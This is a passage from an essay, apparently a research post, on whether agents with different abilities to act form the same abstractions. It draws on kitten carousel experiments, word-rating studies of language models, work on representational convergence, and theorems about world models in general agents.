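- When someone lowers a normal kitten towards a table, it stretches out its paws before it touches the surface.
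- It blinks when an object comes quickly towards its face.
- On a *visual cliff*, a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just below one side and far below the other, it steps down onto the side that looks shallow.

The active kittens passed all three tests. Held later wrote that this took about 30 hours in the apparatus on average. The passive kittens had seen just as much but failed. On the visual cliff, they stepped down on the deep side about as often as on the shallow one. Once they could run around in a lit room, they learned to pass all three tests within days.

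### What the passive kittens lacked

Held and Hein concluded that an animal must move itself to develop normal visual skills. A stronger interpretation is that the passive kittens saw no difference between a shallow step and a long drop because they had never been able to act on that difference. If so, this would be a case of an abstraction that depends on the actions available to the animal.

The experiment doesn't establish this. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* points out that both kittens may have had the same visual experiences. The passive one may have seen the drop but not yet learned to connect what it saw to the movements of its legs. The quick recovery fits this explanation, but the kittens could also have learned to see depth within those few days.

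A later experiment by Hein, Held and a colleague makes the explanation more plausible. Each kitten had one eye open while it walked and the other open while it rode. Afterwards, it could guide its movements with the first eye but not the second. A kitten that avoids obstacles with one eye presumably has whatever concept of an obstacle it needs, so its failure with the other eye more likely comes from a missing connection between that eye and its legs.

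Attention may also have played a part. A kitten that sits in a basket all day has little reason to look carefully at striped walls. When Richard Walk and his colleagues repeated the experiment, they added a group of passive kittens that could control the motor-driven carts they rode in, and another group whose carts never moved but faced something more interesting. Walk concluded that attention could take the place of walking. The kittens that controlled their carts are a debatable test of this, because steering a cart is also a way of acting on the surroundings. The kittens in stationary carts are harder to explain if only self-produced movement matters.

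Yoked input also leaves the two kittens with different information. The active kitten knows when it is about to step left and can learn how the stripes move when it does. The passive kitten sees the same stripes but doesn't know about the step. In the two-bit box, Dan is in the same position if he watches the lamp without knowing which button somebody has pressed. If it lights up, he can't tell whether a is 1, b is 1 or they differ. If he knows that Alice pressed P, he learns a as reliably as she does.

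A researcher can't pass this knowledge from one kitten to another, but can record one artificial agent's commands and give them to a second agent along with the images. The second agent would then have the same data as the first, so any remaining difference between their summaries would have to come from something else, such as what each agent can do.

The choice of test matters just as much, because all of Held and Hein's tests required a kitten to move in the right way and so couldn't detect a distinction that the kitten saw but didn't use. A better test would have required no walking or reaching. For example, researchers could have fed a passive kitten after showing it a deep drop but not after a shallow one, and watched whether it came to expect food only after the deep drop. That would have shown that the kitten could tell the drops apart before it could act on the difference. If the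 kitten paid attention to both drops but never learned this, the carousel experiment would support the action-relative account much more strongly than it does now.

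## Concepts in language models and in people

Early in training, a language model has even less control over its input than the kitten in the basket, which could move its head. The model predicts the next word in text that people wrote, and its predictions do not affect the text it receives next. If concepts depend on what an agent can do, a model trained this way should differ from people most clearly in its concepts of bodily action.

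### Rating words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 4,400 English words that people had already rated in two large surveys. In one, 829 people judged general qualities, such as how good or bad a word's meaning is and how easy it is to picture. In the other, 3,500 people judged how much they experience what each word refers to through each of six senses (the sixth is sensation inside the body) and through actions with each of five body parts, such as the hands and arms.

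Four models, all now several generations old, answered the same questions. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. The researchers checked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with one another, and counted a match if the model's agreement was not clearly lower.

| Kind of rating | Comparisons (models × ratings) | Matches |
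|---|---|---|
| General qualities | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Actions | 20 | 2 |

All six matches for senses and actions came from GPT-4. PaLM's action ratings had almost no relation to those of individual people.

A second analysis combined the ratings within each group to see which words a model treats as similar, for example whether "pasta" is closer to "noodles" than to "roses". For the two OpenAI models, agreement with people was lowest for actions. For the two Google models, it was about equally low for actions and senses, so the special difficulty with actions is less general than the first table suggests.

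The wording of the questions also matters. When Xu and colleagues asked the model how much it experienced something, it kept replying that it had no body, so they asked how much "human beings" experience it instead. They argue, correctly, that a model still has to use its own representations to answer. But the task became predicting other people's reports, and someone who has never skied can still guess that others will connect skiing with their legs.

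### What images added

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives more figures for the OpenAI models. The figures are rank correlations with people's average ratings, where 1 means the model and people put the words in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Rating | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
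| Good or bad | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Easy to picture | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experienced by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experienced through the feet and legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |

GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the ratings closest to vision. Across all 18 ratings, closeness to vision accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, and 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Training on images is a plausible cause, but the companies have published little about how else the models in each pair differ, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

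The rating for feet and legs also improved, although looking at photographs gives no practice in moving them. For hands and arms, GPT-4's ratings matched individual people's ratings more closely than those people's ratings matched one another, perhaps because one person's ratings are erratic and the model's resemble an average. On a separate set of ratings about grasping, GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with people's, so a system without hands can evidently learn a lot about how people use theirs.

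### Missing actions or missing sensations?

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the models' difficulty with actions. One is that people describe movements less often than other qualities, which leaves less for a model to learn from. The other is that concepts of action depend more on bodily experience. For the second, they cite evidence that damage to the brain's motor areas makes it harder for people to process action words.

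Even the second explanation supports the action-relative account only if the missing experience is the ability to act. A person who kicks a ball also feels their leg move and their foot hit the ball, and the models lack both the action and the feeling.

The detailed results suggest that missing sensation, or missing text about it, matters a lot. GPT-4 fell furthest short of the agreement between people on hearing, by about 1.1 standard deviations, compared with less than 0.4 for any body part. The other three models each fell furthest short on taste. Hearing requires no action, so a lack of actions can't explain GPT-4's largest gap.

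*Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which Wu and colleagues further trained models on some of the human sense and action ratings. This improved the models' own ratings substantially without giving them a body or any new actions. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, question whether researchers can fully separate language from the senses, because language may already contain much of what the senses reveal. The same is true of actions, since a text about football mentions feet fairly often.

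Whatever causes the gap, the ratings test the action-relative account only indirectly. A model could give "torso" a low rating without grouping situations by what it can do in them, or rate it correctly without grouping them as a person would.

### Ways of moving through a scene

Bartnik and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring such groupings in *Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior*. They showed people photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes and asked which of six ways of moving, such as walking, swimming or climbing, they could use in each. The answers divided the scenes into distinct clusters, and describing the differences took at least three dimensions, so people weren't simply rating how easy each scene was to cross.

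The researchers also scanned the brains of people looking at the photographs. In visual areas that respond to scenes, places that allowed similar movements produced similar patterns of activity. This similarity was separate from similarity in the objects, surface materials or type of place, and it didn't depend on the task people were doing in the scanner. In a conference presentation of the project, Bartnik, Vukšić and colleagues (2024) noted that earlier studies had disagreed about whether these areas represent possible movements.

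Artificial vision networks trained to recognise objects, classify scenes or do other visual tasks matched people's representations of objects better than those of possible movements. The two can differ because the same object can allow different movements at different times. For example, a person can swim in a lake in July and perhaps walk across it in January.

This is good evidence that people group scenes by possible actions, even while lying still, but weaker evidence that the networks fail to do so *because* they can't move. Most of the networks had learned to name things, and a network can often name a frozen lake without working out whether the ice will hold a person's weight. When the researchers trained networks directly on labels for possible movements, or used language descriptions that focused on those movements, the results came closer to people's answers. These networks still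 couldn't walk or swim, so the improvement must have come from their training task and data.

But none of the networks fully matched people. The gap might come from a lack of action, but it might also come from the lack of depth and motion in still photographs, or from the many other differences between the networks and brains. Comparing people who walk with people who use wheelchairs would test the action-relative account more directly, because both groups have the same kind of eyes but only people who walk can use a flight of stairs as a route.

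### Do neural networks converge?

The evidence for convergence looks stronger in comparisons between models. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become larger and more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if one network learned from images and another from text. They called this the *platonic representation hypothesis*, after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) illustrates the idea by treating images, text and brain activity as different projections of one underlying reality.

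Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues' work as evidence for natural abstractions. They also cite engineers' success in grafting parts of one network onto another and in merging networks. They conclude that convergence of internal concepts is largely the default outcome.

A network represents each item as a long list of numbers. Two networks' lists may differ in length, and their individual numbers may have unrelated meanings. Researchers therefore give both networks matching items and compare how each arranges them. One method uses nearest neighbours. Suppose a vision network processes 1,001 photographs and a language network processes their captions. For a photograph of a dog on a beach, we find the ten photographs that the vision network places closest to it, and the ten captions that the language network places closest to its caption. If four of the ten match, the overlap for this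 item is 40 per cent, and the score is the average overlap across all items. Unrelated networks would score about 1 per cent, because the ten neighbours in each network come from a possible thousand.

Global methods instead compare the similarities between all pairs of items at once. The most common one, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), can give unrelated networks a high score if they represent each item with a long list of numbers and there are few test items. A hundred points scattered at random in a space with a million dimensions are all almost equally far apart, so two unrelated scatters have nearly the same table of distances.

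*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that this effect can make wider networks look more alike by chance. Depth causes a second problem, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 chances to find a match, and two with 48 layers give 2,304. Larger networks tend to be both wider and deeper, so their scores can rise even if they have nothing more in common.

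To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items, so that the dog photograph might be paired with a caption about a bridge. They repeated the whole comparison on many shuffles, including the search for the best pair of layers, and counted only similarity above what shuffling usually produced. The trend towards global convergence then largely disappeared. Items still tended to have the same neighbours in networks trained on images and networks trained on text, but the distances between those neighbours did not match. Gröger and colleagues named this narrower claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

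Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute part of that result. They show that correcting for the choice of the best layers can itself remove the global trend, so global convergence remains an open question. They also rank standards of agreement from weak to strong, with shared neighbours near the weak end and the platonic hypothesis at the strong end. Even undisputed evidence of shared neighbours would therefore fall well short of the original claim. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

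*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), however, calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, while acknowledging that the measures are inconsistent and that researchers do not agree on what the networks are converging towards.

### What a similarity score leaves out

Even a similarity score that everyone accepted would not settle whether two networks have the same abstractions. Suppose two networks store the speed and temperature of gears, but one spreads the gears out mainly by speed and the other mainly by temperature. A gear's nearest neighbours in the first network will be gears that turn at similar speeds, while in the second they will be gears at similar temperatures. The two lists of neighbours may barely overlap, even though either network's variables can be calculated from the other's by rescaling.

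A high score can mislead in the opposite direction. Photographs of latched and bolted doors look almost the same, and any decent vision network will place both near other doors and far from dogs. So two networks could get a high score even if only one of them distinguished a latch from a bolt, the small difference that matters for the action-relative account.

Similarity also doesn't have to come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA score of 0.864 between untrained language models with random settings and 0.612 between trained ones, so training made the models less alike by this measure. The shuffling test wouldn't necessarily rule out such similarity, because two untrained networks of similar design can respond to the same sentences in related ways. The trained models were most alike in the layers that process the input and on problems they failed to solve.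 *Convergence Without Understanding* attributes what the trained models share to their common design and the statistics of language.

Training could replace a crude similarity between networks with a smaller but more meaningful one, and a single score can't distinguish the two. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* gives some evidence that training produces agreement. Early in training, its networks often agreed with each other less than the image features they started from did, but agreement often rose again with further training. Networks that used features from an older type of vision network did not clearly converge with the rest, so design still affected agreement.

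There is also the problem of whether the networks use what they have in common. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that shared patterns may be accidental correlations, and argues that researchers should study what a representation does as part of a working system. (Changing a network's internal activity and watching what happens is one way to do this.)

### Concepts that come with the text

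Even if better measures eventually confirm the strong form of convergence, they would not show that language models independently formed the same abstractions as people. The models learned from text written by people who have hands, and this text already distinguishes a handle from a hinge, a cup from a bowl, and pushing from pulling.

Images don't solve this problem. People took most of the photographs, usually from about head height, and chose subjects that interested them. Many show objects made to fit human hands. Captions and category labels add human concepts directly.

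Language models show signs of this inheritance. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three of four models reliably grouped words on related topics, but only one reliably grouped synonyms whose wording hid their shared meaning. For example, "doctor" and "hospital" are related words, while "doctor" and "physician" are synonyms. Related words often occur in the same texts, so the result is consistent with the idea that models agree because they learned from similar writing. But the study doesn't settle the question, partly because it covers only four models.

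This inheritance also weakens Wentworth and Lorell's broader case, which cites convergence among people, between people and AI systems, and among AI systems. These three lines of evidence are not independent, because people mostly have similar bodies, AI systems learn from what people produce, and different AI systems learn from much the same material. An agreement that arose because people have similar hands could therefore appear in all three.

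A defender of natural abstractions can fairly reply that how well the concepts transfer still matters. A system with no body learned to use thousands of them, including many about actions it has never performed. This supports the claim that general-purpose systems can learn any natural abstraction once they encounter it, which is one of the four claims into which Jenner and colleagues divide the natural abstraction hypothesis. It gives little support to the claim that such systems would find the same abstractions by themselves.

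Human concepts are also useful for the model's task, which is to predict what people write. Knowing what a person could do to a latched door helps predict what that person will write about it. The concept "latched" is therefore useful even to a model that will never turn a handle, so both accounts predict that models and people will agree here.

The agreement would count as independent only if the system had learned from a world that people had not described, labelled or arranged for it. Such a world is much easier to provide in a simulation than on the internet.

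### Models that act through software

Early in training, language models only predict text, so it is fair to say they take no actions. Developers now also train them on tasks that require actions, and people use them to search the web, run programs and edit files.

Besides learning to predict text, the models in the word-rating study had some training in which people judged their answers. Xu and colleagues think this made little difference to the results, partly because the method penalises a model for moving too far from its original predictions. That reasoning may not apply to long training on software tasks, which rewards a model for what its actions achieve. None of the studies described here tests whether such training changes a model's concepts.

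The action-relative account predicts that a model will come to track distinctions that affect what it can do, such as the difference between crashes that a restart will fix and crashes that it won't. But finding this distinction in a model after training would be weak evidence for the account, because programmers have written about crashes and restarts for decades and the model could have learned it from their text. Researchers would have to compare the model with an earlier version of itself, preferably using a distinction that is missing from its training text and is useful only because of its new actions.

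## Whether general capability removes the difference

Most of the agents described so far are narrow, such as the robots with a handful of skills. A defender of natural abstractions can accept that these agents summarise the world differently but expect the differences to fade as agents become more capable. Wentworth argues this in his reply to *Abstractions are not Natural*, and it is a serious challenge to the action-relative account.

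### The pixel game

The post describes a game on a six-by-six grid of pixels, each black or white. A player sees the whole grid, moves a cursor one pixel at a time and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. At the end, the player gets a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. One program that plays perfectly lists what to do at each of the 36 pixels. A much shorter one sorts the pixels into "top half" and "bottom half". A player that has to save memory will therefore form these two categories, while a player with plenty of memory may not.

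Suppose a second player, also short of memory, gets points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the central four-by-four square. It will form the categories "rim" and "centre" instead, although it has the same view and moves as the first. The critic concludes that agents share abstractions only if they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. With that many conditions, the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical agents think alike.

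A small change to the game makes those two players differ in their actions instead of their goals. Suppose both want as many black pixels as possible, but Alice can flip only whole rows and Bob only whole columns. Alice needs to know which rows have fewer than three black pixels, and Bob needs to know which columns do. Each can play perfectly with six yes-or-no variables, and neither player's six determine the other's.

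### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth agrees that agents have to live in mostly the same environment, but he rejects the critic's other conditions. He says agents with different senses can still converge, though he expects this to take more capability the more their senses differ. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, for example, but both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. He says constraints and goals don't have to be similar either, and that a failure to converge when they differ would be one of the clearest refutations of the hypothesis.

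He adds two conditions, that an agent's situation must reward fairly general-purpose capability and that the agent must achieve it. In his view, any environment offers a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions, and a fully general agent must be able to use nearly all of them, sometimes by learning them as needed. Weaker agents use subsets, which overlap more if the agents have similar senses and goals. If the hypothesis is right, even weak agents should draw their abstractions from this discrete set rather than from a continuous range of possibilities.

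Wentworth thinks that reasoning has to use natural abstractions to be both correct and efficient. He doesn't rule out other ways of thinking. An agent could simulate everything in full detail and get correct answers, but this would take an enormous amount of computation or data. It could also use a summary that doesn't fit the world, but then it would make mistakes.

The game with rows and columns shows how general goals can produce agreement. Suppose the players learn their goal only at the start of each round, and it may be to turn any one of the 36 pixels black. Alice now has to know the colour of every pixel to decide whether to flip that pixel's row. Bob has to know every colour too. They need the same variables, although their actions are as different as before.

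An agent may have to prepare for a wide range of goals because it doesn't yet know which one it will pursue. Wentworth gives the example of a game in which the players learn how to win only near the end. Until then, they do best to gather resources and information and to build tools that would help with many possible goals. An agent in that position has good reason to learn many abstractions before it knows which ones it will need.

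### Instruments and tools

Martín Soto worked out with Wentworth how agents might overcome their original limits. An agent starts with the distinctions its senses allow. It can use these to reach correct conclusions about things it can't sense directly, if the same simple laws govern what it can and can't sense, and it can build instruments such as thermal cameras. The new distinctions become almost as familiar to it as the old ones. Agents that reach this stage keep adding distinctions, so their original peculiarities gradually fade. Soto still expected an agent's history to make a small difference, and he wanted quantitative arguments for this. Wentworth agreed with the account.

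The same argument applies to actions. A person without a strong grip can buy a jar opener, and a robot without a gripper may be able to attach one. By the refinement rule, an agent that keeps its old actions and gains new ones never loses a distinction. If Alice and Bob each gain all of the other's actions, and their sensors are still the same, they will have the same action-relative partition.

An agent's *eventual repertoire* is everything it could ever do, with any tool it could build, buy or borrow. General capability removes the difference between two agents' partitions if their eventual repertoires separate the same micro-states. Two chemists who can each make the other's pistons plausibly meet this condition. But if the two-bit box is sealed and Alice has only button P, general capability won't give her button Q.

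Acting is also harder to extend than sensing. Astronomers can study a distant star in infrared using a detector that turns the light into something people can see, but no instrument lets them move the star or switch it off to see what changes. Agents with good enough instruments may therefore agree about what they can observe long before they can act on it in the same ways.

Wentworth also distinguishes knowing that a variable exists from knowing its value. Long before anyone could read DNA, people could work out that something must carry the information that makes trees of one species alike. Similarly, Alice can know that a box has a second bit without being able to find out its value.

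### Resources and distant effects

Wentworth has another reason to expect agents with different goals to care about the same variables. He argues that an agent's present choices affect what it can do far in the future mainly through the resources it ends up with. In a strategy game, for example, a player can eventually move units anywhere on the map, and can tear down buildings and put them up elsewhere. What the player can do much later therefore depends on the amount of resources, and hardly at all on where the units and buildings are now. So players with different plans will compete for the same resources.

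This may also hold for agents with different actions, since a robot with a hook and a robot with a gripper both need to charge their batteries. But what counts as a resource depends partly on what an agent can do. On an empty coast, a sheltered bay keeps many options open for a settler with a fishing boat, and deep soil does the same for a settler with a plough. Wentworth suggests summarising a state by the long-run options it leaves open, which groups states by the actions they make possible. The two settlers would group states the same way only if they had the same long-run options. If they can trade, or if the settler with the plough can build a boat, each has a reason to track both the bay and the soil.

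Wentworth also proposes a different way to define an agent's actions. Someone planning a party affects it through a long series of intermediate states of the world. By the telephone theorem, only a fairly small summary of what the planner does now will survive all those steps. He suggests counting this summary as the action and ignoring the countless small ways the planner's body disturbs the air. It then matters much less where the agent ends and its environment begins, for example whether a driver's car is part of the driver.

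This makes many differences between bodies irrelevant. One host writes invitations by hand and another dictates them, but the guests learn the time and place either way, so the two methods have the same effect on the party.

The action-relative account is consistent with this, as it was with the case of people who open doors with their feet. The difficult cases are those where a difference in how agents can act still changes what they can affect far away. Wentworth compares action at a distance to an array of small antennas whose waves add up to one strong beam. An engineer who can adjust the timing of each antenna can point the beam at a different listener, even one a thousand kilometres away, but an engineer who can change only the total power can't.

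### What a general agent has to know

The critic suggested that defenders of the hypothesis should try to prove that any agent which succeeds at its goals must use certain abstractions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a related result in *General agents contain world models*. Their theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states and an agent with at least two actions to choose from. The agent always sees which state the environment is in, and it can get from any state to any other. The theorem is about the *transition probabilities*, P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.

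A goal can be to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually. It can also be a sequence of such targets, or a choice between several sequences. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of targets in its longest sequence. On every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible policy, where δ is the agent's *failure rate*.

In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. Suppose a robot will push a stiff door ten times, and the door opens on 30 per cent of pushes. With its first move, the robot bets either that the door will open at most r times or that it will open more than r times, and it achieves its goal if it bets correctly. When r = 2, "at most" has a 38 per cent chance of being right, so a perfect robot chooses "more than". When r = 3, "at most" has a 65 per cent chance, so the robot switches to it.

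An onlooker who sees only these choices can work out that the door opens on somewhere between 26 and 35 per cent of pushes. With a hundred pushes, the range would be about a tenth as wide. The same method works for every state and action, so the agent's choices reveal all the transition probabilities. If P̂ is the onlooker's estimate of a probability P, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

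For P = 0.3, a depth of 101 and an agent that succeeds only half as often as it could, the error is at most about 0.09. In this sense, the agent must "contain" a model of the world, even if its designers never gave it one. Richens and colleagues note that this doesn't show the agent uses the model to plan.

An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need such a model. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work, so its choices may not reveal the probabilities.

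Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they tested failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

### Two agents with different actions

The theorem gives good support to the idea that general agents have to learn how the world works, but much less to the idea that two of them must form the same abstractions, because the model it recovers from each agent covers only that agent's own actions.

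Suppose a signal light can be red, amber or green. Alice's button moves it to the next colour nine times out of ten and otherwise does nothing. Bob's button picks one of the three colours at random. Either of them can also wait. According to the theorem, a general agent with Alice's button must know that it works nine times in ten, and one with Bob's button must know that each colour has a one in three chance. Neither has to know what the other's button does, and neither could work it out from their own.

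Their models use the same three colours only because the theorem starts from a list of states that the agent can already see. The theorem therefore can't explain why two agents would arrive at the same list. It also doesn't determine how an agent stores what it knows. For example, the long and short programs for the pixel game make the same choices, but only one of them contains the category "top half".

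The theorem requires that an agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes many of the cases that matter here. For example, a robot that can only push will never open a latched door, so the theorem doesn't cover that case. If the theorem does cover two agents with the same list of states, both can reach every state on it, though they may use different means.

The theorem also leaves some causal questions open. If X and Y are parts of the same state, the transition probabilities generally don't show whether X causes Y or Y causes X. So two general agents could still disagree about which of two averages causes the other, as Alice and Bob did earlier.

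### When agents can't see everything

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose at random. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that this is because the goals refer to the true states. An agent can therefore achieve a goal without noticing, and it needs to know the true probabilities to place its first bet well. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, even an optimal agent might not have to know the underlying world.

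In the two-bit box example, Alice needs to know about b only if somebody sets her a goal that mentions it. If her goals concern only what her lamp does when she presses P, she never needs to know about b.

The agent's tasks in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) fit this problem better. A *test* consists of a sequence of actions and a set of possible observations, and the agent has to bet on whether the actions will produce one of those observations. Two histories are distinguishable if some test is more likely to succeed after one than after the other.

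Suppose a test succeeds 80 per cent of the time after one history and 20 per cent after another, and the two histories are equally common. An agent that treats them as the same has to bet the same way after both. It wins half its bets on average, but could win 80 per cent by telling the histories apart. An agent that does well on average across many such tests therefore has to separate histories that differ this clearly. Nayebi also shows that if agents keep no unnecessary distinctions and their losses shrink towards zero, any two of them will group histories the same way, though they may label the groups differently.

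Nayebi's result applies only to agents that face the same tests, so it is not the proof of convergence that the critic asked for. Each test is a sequence of actions that the agent can perform. Alice's tests consist of pressing P, and Bob's consist of pressing Q. Under Nayebi's result, two capable agents in Alice's position would agree on a, and two in Bob's position would agree on b. Nayebi defines distinguishable histories in almost the same way as the action-relative partition does, so the theorem supports the action-relative account at least as much as it supports Wentworth's. Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

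### Agents that have to choose

Wentworth expects a capable agent to be able to learn any natural abstraction when it needs to, not to track them all at once. Agents that can learn the same things may still have a use for different variables, as with the two mouse laboratories. In the game with a fixed goal, Alice can see every column, but if she has room for only six yes-or-no variables, she should use them for the rows.

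Several recent results suggest that real agents will have to make such choices. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that no realistic agent does equally well on all goals. They prove that if an agent chooses its actions from the current state alone and is even slightly less than optimal, then for any limit below 100 per cent, some deep enough goal will push its failure rate above that limit. Small shortfalls compound, so an agent that does each step 99 per cent as well as possible, for example, will do a 69-step task only half as well as possible.

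Lu and colleagues therefore look at one transition at a time and show that an agent must have an accurate model of the transitions it handles well. Its behaviour doesn't reveal an accurate model of the others. They point out that success often depends on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website. Two agents with different actions may have different critical steps, and so may have accurate models of different parts of the world.

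*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, including Richens, 2026) explains why an agent might leave what it can't do out of its world model. The paper shows that a competent planner needs an accurate model only of the actions its situation allows, such as picking up a block within reach. Suppose a robot has 40 actions, of which five are worth considering, and only one sequence of six actions will work. Random search through all 40 would take about 4 billion attempts on average, and search through the five about 16,000.

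Khetarpal and colleagues also tried this with a simulated robot arm that had to move three blocks close together, using a language model to predict the results of its actions. When the search considered every action, it found no successful plan within its limit of four simulations. When the language model first picked out the actions that seemed possible, the search needed 2.75 simulations on average. These figures come from only four runs. A search that leaves out a necessary action will never succeed, so they keep a small chance of trying the excluded actions. This gives an agent some reason to know about more than its usual actions.

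An agent may sometimes have to leave things out of its model. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) contains an example of a finite system whose full model needs infinitely many states. A model restricted to the futures that can occur when a particular agent is attached to the system needs only finitely many. An agent with limited memory could hold the restricted model but not the full one, and an agent with different actions might make other futures possible.

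Learning a new abstraction when the need arises can also take a long time. Another participant in the discussion with Soto objected that some concepts build on a long series of earlier ones, so an agent with limited time may never reach them. The participant's example was the dance honeybees use to tell each other where to find flowers. People did come to understand it, as Wentworth would expect, but only after years of study by researchers who wanted to know.

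Living among other agents, however, pushes an agent towards sharing their abstractions. One reader of *Abstractions are not Natural* imagined both of its players on the same grid. The player that cares about the top and bottom halves now has a use for "rim" and "centre", because they help it predict what the other player will do. Likewise, the robot that can't turn handles has a use for "door latched" if it works with people who can. This may well be the best reason to expect agreement between agents whose abilities stay different, but it applies only as far as they need to predict each other. If the robot only needs to know that people usually get through the door, it can ignore the latch.

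### How general is general enough?

If two agents with different actions form different abstractions, a defender of the hypothesis can always reply that they weren't general enough. That reply is fair only if we can measure an agent's generality without looking at its abstractions. Wentworth says that full generality requires the ability to use nearly all the natural abstractions. This could turn out to be false if it is a prediction, but using it as a definition of generality would make the hypothesis true whatever the agents did.

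The failure rate that Richens and colleagues use is a more promising measure because it depends only on success at goals. But they compare each agent with the best that any policy could do with the same actions. The robot that can only push can't open a latched door, yet it gets a perfect score on that goal because no policy limited to pushing could do better. It can therefore count as fully general on goals about opening doors without distinguishing a latch from a bolt.

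We could instead compare each robot with the best that any robot could do. The pushing robot would then count as general only after it had found a way to open latched doors. By then, both robots could do the same things to a door, so their agreement would not be evidence about agents whose actions differ.

The choice of goals can also settle in advance whether the agents form the same abstractions. Both robots can achieve the goal "Turn left if the door is latched and right if it is bolted", and it forces both to distinguish latched doors from bolted ones. But whoever wrote the goal had already decided that this distinction matters. The same is true of the theorem's full set of goals, which refers to every state on the list.

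A fair measure would therefore use a wide range of goals that both agents can achieve with their own actions, none of them defined in terms of the disputed distinction. For the two robots, these goals could include finding objects, carrying them through open doors and planning routes around closed ones. If the pushing robot did as well as the other on all of them and still treated latched and bolted doors as the same, lower general capability could not explain the difference in their abstractions.

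## An experiment that could separate the two claims

A direct test would train separate agents in one environment, vary only the actions they can take, and compare the variables they end up using. Every agent would have the same sensors, memory, computing budget and range of goals. Each would start from its own random settings, so that none inherits anything from another.

Some pairs of agents would have identical repertoires of actions. These pairs would provide a baseline, because two networks with the same training still differ a little by chance. Other pairs would have nested repertoires, with one agent able to do everything the other can and more. The most informative pairs would have crossing repertoires, in which each agent can do something the other can't.

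### Expected numbers for the two-bit box

The two-bit box is a good place to try the method because we can calculate what each agent should remember. Button P lights the lamp if bit a is 1, Q if b is 1, and R if the two bits differ. In the sealed box, Alice has only P and can't learn b however capable she is, so a difference between her and Bob would be expected. For the experiment, we therefore add four dials to the box. The two on the left both show a, and the two on the right both show b. They light up briefly at the start of each round and then go dark.

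The agent next receives an instruction either to press its button if the lamp will light or to press it if the lamp will stay dark. A correct decision earns one point. Because the instruction comes after the dials have gone dark, the agent has to remember something about the box rather than just a decision. It loses a tenth of a point for each bit it holds in memory.

All the agents see both bits, and each can decide correctly every time with its own button. If Alice and Bob still remember different things, neither missing data nor a lack of ability can explain the difference.

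The *conditional entropy* H(A | B) is the number of bits that remain unknown about Alice's variable to someone who knows Bob's. If Alice remembers only a and Bob only b, H(A | B) and H(B | A) are both 1 bit, because a and b are independent fair coin flips. If both remember the pair (a, b), both entropies are 0. If Alice remembers only a, but another agent has both P and Q and remembers both bits, someone who knows that agent's variable also knows Alice's, while someone who knows only Alice's still lacks 1 bit of that agent's.

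A score of 0 can also mean that an agent has learned nothing, because a blank memory is a function of any other memory. Researchers should therefore compare only agents that do well at the task.

### Agents that learn from someone else's actions

Agents that act differently also collect different data, and a yoked group can separate the two effects. A yoked agent receives another agent's observations without choosing the actions, like the passive kitten in the carousel, but it can also receive the other agent's commands. *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* (2025) points out that datasets for training robots often contain both observations and commands, although a robot that learns from them still can't try an action and see what happens.

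One agent in the yoked group could follow Alice's recordings and then take its tests with button P, as she does. If it forms the same variable as Alice, choosing the actions wasn't necessary for forming it. Two others could receive identical recordings of an agent that presses P and Q at random, with one trained only on decisions about P and the other only on decisions about Q. Because their data are the same, any systematic difference between these two must come from the decisions each was trained on.

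Yoked learners often perform badly, however, which could look like a difference in abstractions. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of networks on 57 Atari games. One network played, and both learned from its experience in the same order. The passive network usually played much worse. After long training, the two preferred different moves in more than 75 per cent of situations on average. In another version, the passive network began as an exact copy of a skilled player but soon lost its skill in all but the easiest games.

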